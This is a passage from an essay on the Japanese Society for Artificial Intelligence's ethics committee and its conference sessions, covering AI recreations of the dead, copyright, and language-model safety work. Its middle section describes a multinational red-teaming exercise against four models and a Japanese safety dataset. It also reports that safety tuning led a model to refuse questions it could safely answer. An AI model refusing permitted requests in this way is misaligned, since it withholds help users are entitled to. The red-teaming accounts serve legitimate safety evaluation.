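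Takeda closed by announcing the AI ELSI Award, which the committee runs to recognise outstanding work on AI's place in society. JSAI's *人工知能学会 AI ELSI 賞の決定について* (2019) describes it as going beyond the usual academic prize because it is open to society at large. In November 2019 JSAI gave the Perspective Award to Toshihiro Kamishima of AIST for research on fairness, and the Practice Award to Kyuri Yamada for the science fiction comic *AI no Idenshi*. JSAI announced the results of a second round in February 2022, but the headline of its news item doesn't name any winners. In the third round Kaira Sekiguchi, Yukio Ohsawa and Koichi Hori won a new Special Category prize for tools that help designers build ethical considerations into products. Hori had been a founding member of the committee. University of Tokyo's *Project Researcher Kaira Sekiguchi, Professor Yukio Ohsawa and Emeritus Professor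 Koichi Hori* (2025) dates the prize to 29 May 2025, but JSAI lists its selection report for the round under 29 May 2026.

### The online conferences of 2020 and 2021

JSAI planned to hold its 2020 conference in Kumamoto but moved it online because of COVID-19 (*2021 年定時社員総会（第 36 回）*, 2021). The committee's session that June was about using AI to "revive" the dead. Its guests came from two projects that had attracted a lot of attention in Japan. One had recreated the voice of the singer Hibari Misora thirty years after her death, and the other had used AI to help make a new comic in the style of Osamu Tezuka, the creator of Astro Boy.

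Yuji Inoue of the broadcaster NHK, who produced the Misora project, said that viewers reacted warmly to a documentary in September 2019, but that more of them called it blasphemous or a way to make money after the synthetic Misora appeared on the New Year's Eve song programme. Ryunosuke Daido of Yamaha, who synthesised the voice, thought viewers objected partly because they believed the AI acted by itself. It could read the sequence of notes in a score, but people had decided what the performance should convey.

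Consent was a simpler problem for the Tezuka project because Macoto Tezka was a creator, a family member and a rights holder. He thought rights holders should encourage new experiments while making sure nobody unfairly damaged the artist's image. Satoshi Kurihara, by then at Keio University, had worked on the technology.

A viewer asked what to do when the family cannot or will not agree. According to Ema's report for JSAI, the panel thought that consent might not always be necessary, but that one should ask for it as a courtesy if it was easy to obtain. This rule is weak because it offers the least protection when the family is hard to find or likely to refuse. The families in both projects were willing, so the guests had never faced such a case.

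Takeda disagreed with the general caution and thought both projects had worried too much about acceptance by families and society. He asked whether the wishes of the dead and the bereaved should always come first, and pointed out that photography had also changed relations between the living and the dead. The comparison is limited, because a photograph records something the person did, whereas the synthetic Misora was a performance the singer never gave. The discussion then turned to whether archives should keep data on very public figures even when relatives disagree.

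How long ago the person had died seemed to matter as much as principle. Inoue quoted a record company director who had been in charge of Misora and would not have forgiven the project twenty years after her death, but accepted it after thirty. A survey by the science museum Miraikan suggested that the public was divided. About 47% of respondents wanted to use an AI that faithfully reproduced a dead person's words and actions, compared with 60% for an AI lover and 91% for AI in medical care.

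The panellists agreed that both works were human expression, made with AI as a tool, and Tezka wanted future projects to state this clearly. They left open whether people should decide before they die or leave the choice to their families.

The 2021 conference was also online. On 8 June the committee held a proposed session, "The form of AI that society wants: towards a sustainable AI society", organised by Takeda and Ema. The entry in JSAI's programme doesn't list the speakers or their arguments. On 26 June JSAI posted a report on the session.

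The committee also held events outside the annual conference. In January 2021 JSAI announced a symposium on diversity and inclusion in the AI research community. None of the committee's conference sessions from 2018 to 2022 had a title so closely related to the complaints about the 2014 journal cover.

### Creativity and copyright at JSAI2022

In the 2020 session, committee member Tomoaki Sato of Aoyama Gakuin University predicted that copyright would become a legal issue for AI-assisted works. The committee held a session on AI creativity and copyright at JSAI2022 in Kyoto on 14 June 2022 and also streamed it to the public.

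Takeda moderated again. The panelists were Matsubara, the former JSAI president, now at the University of Tokyo; Kurihara; Masatoshi Hamanaka of RIKEN; Youichiro Miyake of the game company Square Enix; and Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer. Each was to speak for about ten minutes before a general discussion. None of them could speak, as Tezka could, both as an artist and as the owner of the rights to another artist's work.

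The committee gave its reasons in JSAI's announcement, *【開催告知】2022年度人工知能学会全国大会「AIによるクリエイティビティと著作権」（2022/6/14）* (2022). It wrote that in the early days of deep learning, people had sometimes stressed threats such as the singularity, the idea that AI will outgrow human control. Now they understood the technology's value and limits more accurately, and realistic uses were coming into view, so it was a good time to discuss again what society could expect from AI. The announcement mentions copyright only in its title, so it is unclear whether the committee had in mind the use of artists' work to train AI, the ownership of what AI produces, or both. Readers can look for the panel's answers in the report that JSAI posted on 21 June. The committee's assessment that people now understood AI's limits predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than six months after the panel.

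## Generative AI, language model safety and alignment: the sessions of 2023 to 2025

On 25 April 2023, nearly five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Ethics Committee posted a message about large generative models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of data to produce text, images and other material. JSAI issued the message in its own name, whereas the committee's 2016 draft code had carried a warning that it was not JSAI's official position.

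Six weeks later, Kawazoe (2023), in *President's statement*, set out the position of another Japanese learned society, the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers. He thought it undesirable to halt research on generative AI unthinkingly, but wanted researchers to follow the consensus of society, anticipate the consequences of their work and check training data for legal and ethical problems. He left the use of trained models to social and policy debate, and offered the institute's expertise when their output went against social consensus. This division of labour is convenient for engineers, but it fits poorly with JSAI's Ethical Guidelines, which require members to warn society of danger, because many of the dangers come from how people use a model.

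In June 2023, JSAI also held a seminar on correctly understanding what ChatGPT can do. It drew 233 people, according to JSAI's *2024 年定時社員総会（第 39 回）* (2024), the papers for its 2024 general meeting. The next seminar, on causal inference, drew 84.

### Kumamoto 2023 and Hamamatsu 2024

JSAI2023 took place in Kumamoto and online from 6 to 9 June 2023. The committee had announced in April that it would hold a proposed session there. JSAI did not mark any session as the committee's in its later list, but a likely match is one whose title translates roughly as "Humans are losing in art too: will AI hack even our sense of beauty?" Its four organisers were Takeda, who had chaired the committee's 2019 and 2022 discussions; Nakagawa, the keynote speaker in 2019; Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University; and a participant from the company CuePoint.

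The title is far gloomier than the committee's confident announcement of its 2022 copyright session. It also presents AI as a rival, whereas the committee's guests in 2020 described AI as a tool. JSAI's list doesn't include the panel's speeches or conclusions, so the panel may well have rejected the premise of its title.

Matsubara and Miyake, who had both sat on the 2022 panel, helped organise a more hopeful session on how human creativity would change as it evolved together with AI. Other sessions covered trust in AI, technical standards and systems that converse with people. JSAI listed Katsue Nagakura, an early member of the Ethics Committee, and Masanori Takano of the internet company CyberAgent as the organisers of a session on diversity, equity and inclusion in computer science and AI. Its subject came closest to what critics of the journal cover had complained about nine years earlier.

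The committee's news page has no notice of a session at JSAI2024, held in Hamamatsu from 28 to 31 May. This is weak evidence that there was none, since the page also omits the committee's 2025 session.

The standing submission category "AI and Society" filled seven sessions in Hamamatsu. JSAI's *AI and Society* (2024) shows how broad the category was. The presenters' co-authors included staff of the advertising agency Dentsu, the housebuilder Daiwa House and the Tanpopo-no-Ye Foundation, an arts organisation for people with disabilities. Yuka Takedomi of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and eight colleagues studied how Twitter users' discussion of COVID-19 vaccination changed, by counting words and then reading the posts closely. Work like this uses computing to study society, so the number of "AI and Society" papers is a poor measure of how many researchers were working on AI's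 ethics or safety.

One organised session, OS-17, may have dealt at least partly with governance. JSAI (2024) lists six organisers, all from Toyota Motor, its research laboratory or the car-parts makers Denso and Aisin. Masayuki Okamoto of Toyota presented a paper with six co-authors, whose affiliations included a law firm, the Supreme Court's Legal Training and Research Institute, the University of Tokyo's school of public policy and a company called Smart Governance. These affiliations suggest that the paper had a legal or regulatory subject, but they are the only evidence for this and do not show what the rest of the session covered.

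### Testing language models at JSAI2025

JSAI2025, held in Osaka from 27 to 30 May, drew 4,940 people, according to JSAI. That was up from 3,803 in Hamamatsu and almost five times the attendance at Matsuyama in 2014. On the afternoon of 29 May, researchers held a two-part organised session, OS-42, on the safety of large language models.

JSAI (2025) lists nine organisers. Akiko Murakami was at the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2024 to work on methods of evaluating AI safety. Satoshi Sekine was at NII, and Masao Utiyama was at another national laboratory, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. Takeshi Kojima was at the University of Tokyo, and Masaru Isonuma was at both the University of Tokyo and the University of Edinburgh. Masahiro Kaneko and Ayana Niwa were at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Daisuke Oba was at the Japanese company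 ELYZA and the Institute of Science Tokyo, and Danushka Bollegala was at the University of Liverpool and Amazon.

Ema spoke in the first part about an international exercise in red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. In *Towards a Safe Large-Scale Multilingual and Multicultural Language Model*, Ema (2025) argued that what counts as a risk or harmful content differs between regions and cultures, so people have to keep identifying it and need collaborators from many fields to do so. In Nagoya in 2017, she had made a similar point about ethics documents.

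Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge. The Japanese participants described it at a webinar on 11 November 2024, which Tokyo College's *多文化・多言語対応の安全な大規模言語モデルの構築を目指して* (2024) summarises. The organisers wanted to correct a Western bias in existing tests. They aimed to give developers data on how their models fail in particular regions, to agree on a common classification of risks and a common method, and to build a network of experts.

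More than 100 people from nine countries met in Singapore from 3 to 5 November 2024. Sekine led the Japanese party of ten, which included Naoto Kiribuchi of the AI Safety Institute, Teresa Tsukiji of the Japan Deep Learning Association and Haruka Maeda of Kyoto University, who had spoken on discrimination in insurance at JSAI2021. Before travelling, the teams worked on definitions of bias and settled on four categories that mattered everywhere: gender, nationality or geography, socio-economic status, and race, religion or ethnicity. Countries then proposed their own categories, with India adding caste, South Korea appearance and Vietnam age. The Japanese team thought all three also mattered in Japan.

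On the second day, the participants practised ways of writing prompts and learned the rules for labelling results. On the third day, they spent about four hours attacking four models, from suppliers that included Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, and labelled the replies as they went. The national teams were to continue producing and labelling data until January 2025.

In January 2024, Sekine's group at NII began work on the safety of LLM-jp, a Japanese language model project. At first, when a user asked for brutal methods of killing, the system explained them in polite Japanese. After the group added 200 example instructions in February, the system declined to answer questions about hurting people. By November the set, called AnswerCarefully, had grown to 1,800 examples, 37% of them about problems specific to Japan. The Japanese topics the group collected include discrimination by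 educational background. A developer that has tuned its model against racial and gender bias in English may never have tested how the model chooses, in Japanese, between two job applicants who differ only in the prestige of their universities.

Sekine acknowledged that a model trained this way also begins to refuse questions it could safely answer. Three people rated each reply, and he put the variation between them at 15 to 25%, about the same as for automated rating. If one rater judged a reply safe and another judged it unsafe, or if their scores were far enough apart, he counted the disagreement as large and the case went to a further decision. With that much variation, a small difference between two models' safety scores means little. One participant worried that publishing the examples might spread slurs and dangerous information. Sekine shared the concern, but had only required an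 email address from anyone who downloaded them.

Tsukiji reported that the results in Singapore reflected a gap between languages. English, French and Spanish have plentiful data and safety work, while Japanese and other Asian languages have less. This is the challenge's most useful finding for Japan, where people mostly use models developed abroad. The contest format limits what else one can conclude. Sekine compared the event to a hackathon and admitted that his team could not match the winners, who had generated questions in bulk and tuned them repeatedly. Skilled attackers with four hours can show that a failure is possible, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. Ema said that the link between a biased reply and actual harm still needed research.

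Sekine also objected to developers leaving users to make the final judgement on whether a model is safe. He wanted the AI Safety Institute or a private body, advised by specialists, to give some form of endorsement. He estimated that an event like Singapore's would cost about 20 million yen in Japan and doubted that the institute could pay for it.

The institute was at least involved in Osaka, where its Takayuki Semitsu presented a paper in the second part of OS-42, written with six others including Murakami and Sekine. Three of the seven authors, Sekine, Tsukiji and Tasuku Sasaki of the University of Tokyo, had been on the red team in Singapore. The author list is not enough to tell what they tested or found, but it shows how small the field was. Sekine led safety work on a Japanese model, built a dataset for testing such models, helped organise the session and wrote with staff of the institute,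 which he hoped would endorse models. This overlap helps people share methods quickly, but it would be a weakness if the institute ever had to judge a model built by its own collaborators.

### Explanation and trust

The day before, a two-part organised session on philosophy and ethics, OS-4, had covered problems that red teaming can miss. Moto Kamiura of Doshisha University organised it with Minao Kukita of Nagoya University, Shigeo Kawashima of Aoyama Gakuin University, Kiyotaka Naoe of Tohoku University and Rafal Rzepka of Hokkaido University.

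Kamiura (2025), in *Explicability as an AI Principle*, sorted work on AI ethics into four approaches: case studies and surveys of technical trends, governance, technologies for alignment, and philosophy. Within philosophy, he focused on explicability, roughly the demand that people be able to understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. He thought scientists and engineers could contribute more to explicability than to other ethical questions about AI. He proposed describing a system through four elements: its inputs and outputs, its constraints, its objectives and its architecture.

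A shopping assistant shows what the elements might add. The input is a customer's question about running shoes, and the output is a recommendation. A constraint might rule out shoes that are out of stock, and the architecture might be a language model connected to a catalogue. The customer could know all this and still not know that the shop had built the assistant to maximise profit per sale. The customer wants shoes that fit, and only a statement of the objective would reveal the conflict. Kamiura likewise connected the relationship between designers' objectives and users' purposes to the alignment problem.

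The objective is also the hardest of the four elements to state truthfully. A shop can disclose what it told its engineers to maximise, but a system that learns may pursue a different objective, as Yamakawa had warned in Nagoya. Fully describing the designer's intentions would formally satisfy Kamiura's third element but could still leave the customer misinformed about what the assistant does.

In *A Consideration on Trustworthy Artificial Moral Agents and Humans' Trust(worthiness)* (2025), Kei Fukuhara of Nagoya University considered how handing over moral conduct to artificial agents could cause harm even if the agents deserved people's trust. People judge whether to trust one another from clues about each other's intentions and abilities. An agent that acts on someone's behalf may hide those clues, making it harder to decide whether that person is trustworthy or deserves moral credit.

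If a manager's AI assistant notices that an employee is ill, rearranges her deadlines and sends a kind message, the employee is better off but can no longer tell whether the manager cares about her or would have remembered. A label disclosing the use of AI would help only partly, because it would not show what the manager would have done without the assistant.

Fukuhara stopped short of concluding that people should avoid such agents, which might relieve the burden that being trusted too much can be. But people who merely outsource their moral conduct may become worse at it, so designers and users have to guard against that. The argument is strongest where the act matters mainly as a sign of someone's character, as with an apology. It is weaker for duties such as paying a bill on time, where the recipient mostly needs the money and people have long relied on reminders and standing orders.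 How much trust would suffer is an empirical question that testing single replies could not settle, since every message the manager's assistant sent might be faultless.

Alignment also came up in a session organised by younger groups outside the committee. According to JSAI (2025), the organisers of OS-32, held on the evening of 29 May, were Ryota Takatsuki of the University of Tokyo and the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese association that promotes alignment research; Gouki Minegishi, also of the University of Tokyo; Yosuke Miyanishi of CyberAgent and the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology; and Yu Takagi of NII. This gave an alignment organisation a role in choosing papers for Japan's main AI conference, eight years after Yamakawa had raised the problem on a panel.

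### The committee's question about 2050

While Semitsu was presenting the AI Safety Institute's paper, the Ethics Committee was holding a special session in another room on how humans and AI ought to live together in 2050. Both this session and the second part of OS-42 ran from 3:40 to 5:20. JSAI's *倫理委員会特別企画「2050年の人とAIのあるべき共生社会について考える」* (2025) lists Kurihara, Takeda and Nakagawa as organisers. Only the session's title, time and organisers are on the public record, so what the participants said is unknown.

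The question goes back to Article 9 of the guidelines, on AI as a member of society. It also concerns a more distant future than the committee's members had once been willing to consider. In Hakodate in 2015, Takeda's forecast covered only about the next twenty years, a period that ends around fifteen years before 2050.

The people in OS-42 worked on a much shorter timescale than a panel making proposals for 2050. A red team can find that a model gives a harmful answer in Japanese, report it to the developer and test the model again after the next update. A panel that gets a proposal for 2050 wrong will not find out for decades. The testing was clearly more useful to anyone using a language model in 2025.

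It nonetheless depended on judgements of the kind the committee was asking about. Before the teams in Singapore could count biased replies, they had to decide whether appearance or age belonged on the list, which meant deciding how people should treat one another. Fukuhara's problem falls between the subjects of the two sessions, because it could arise with assistants much like existing ones but would build up over years and across many relationships. Without a link to present research, a discussion of 2050 would mostly be about hopes, but it could be valuable if it helped people identify slow changes like this early enough to measure them.

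The committee announced another session for the December 2025 joint meeting of JSAI's research groups. JSAI held its next annual conference, the fortieth, in Gunma and online from 8 to 12 June 2026 (JSAI, 2026). The day after it ended, the committee posted recommendations on its news page marking the 40th anniversary of the society's founding.
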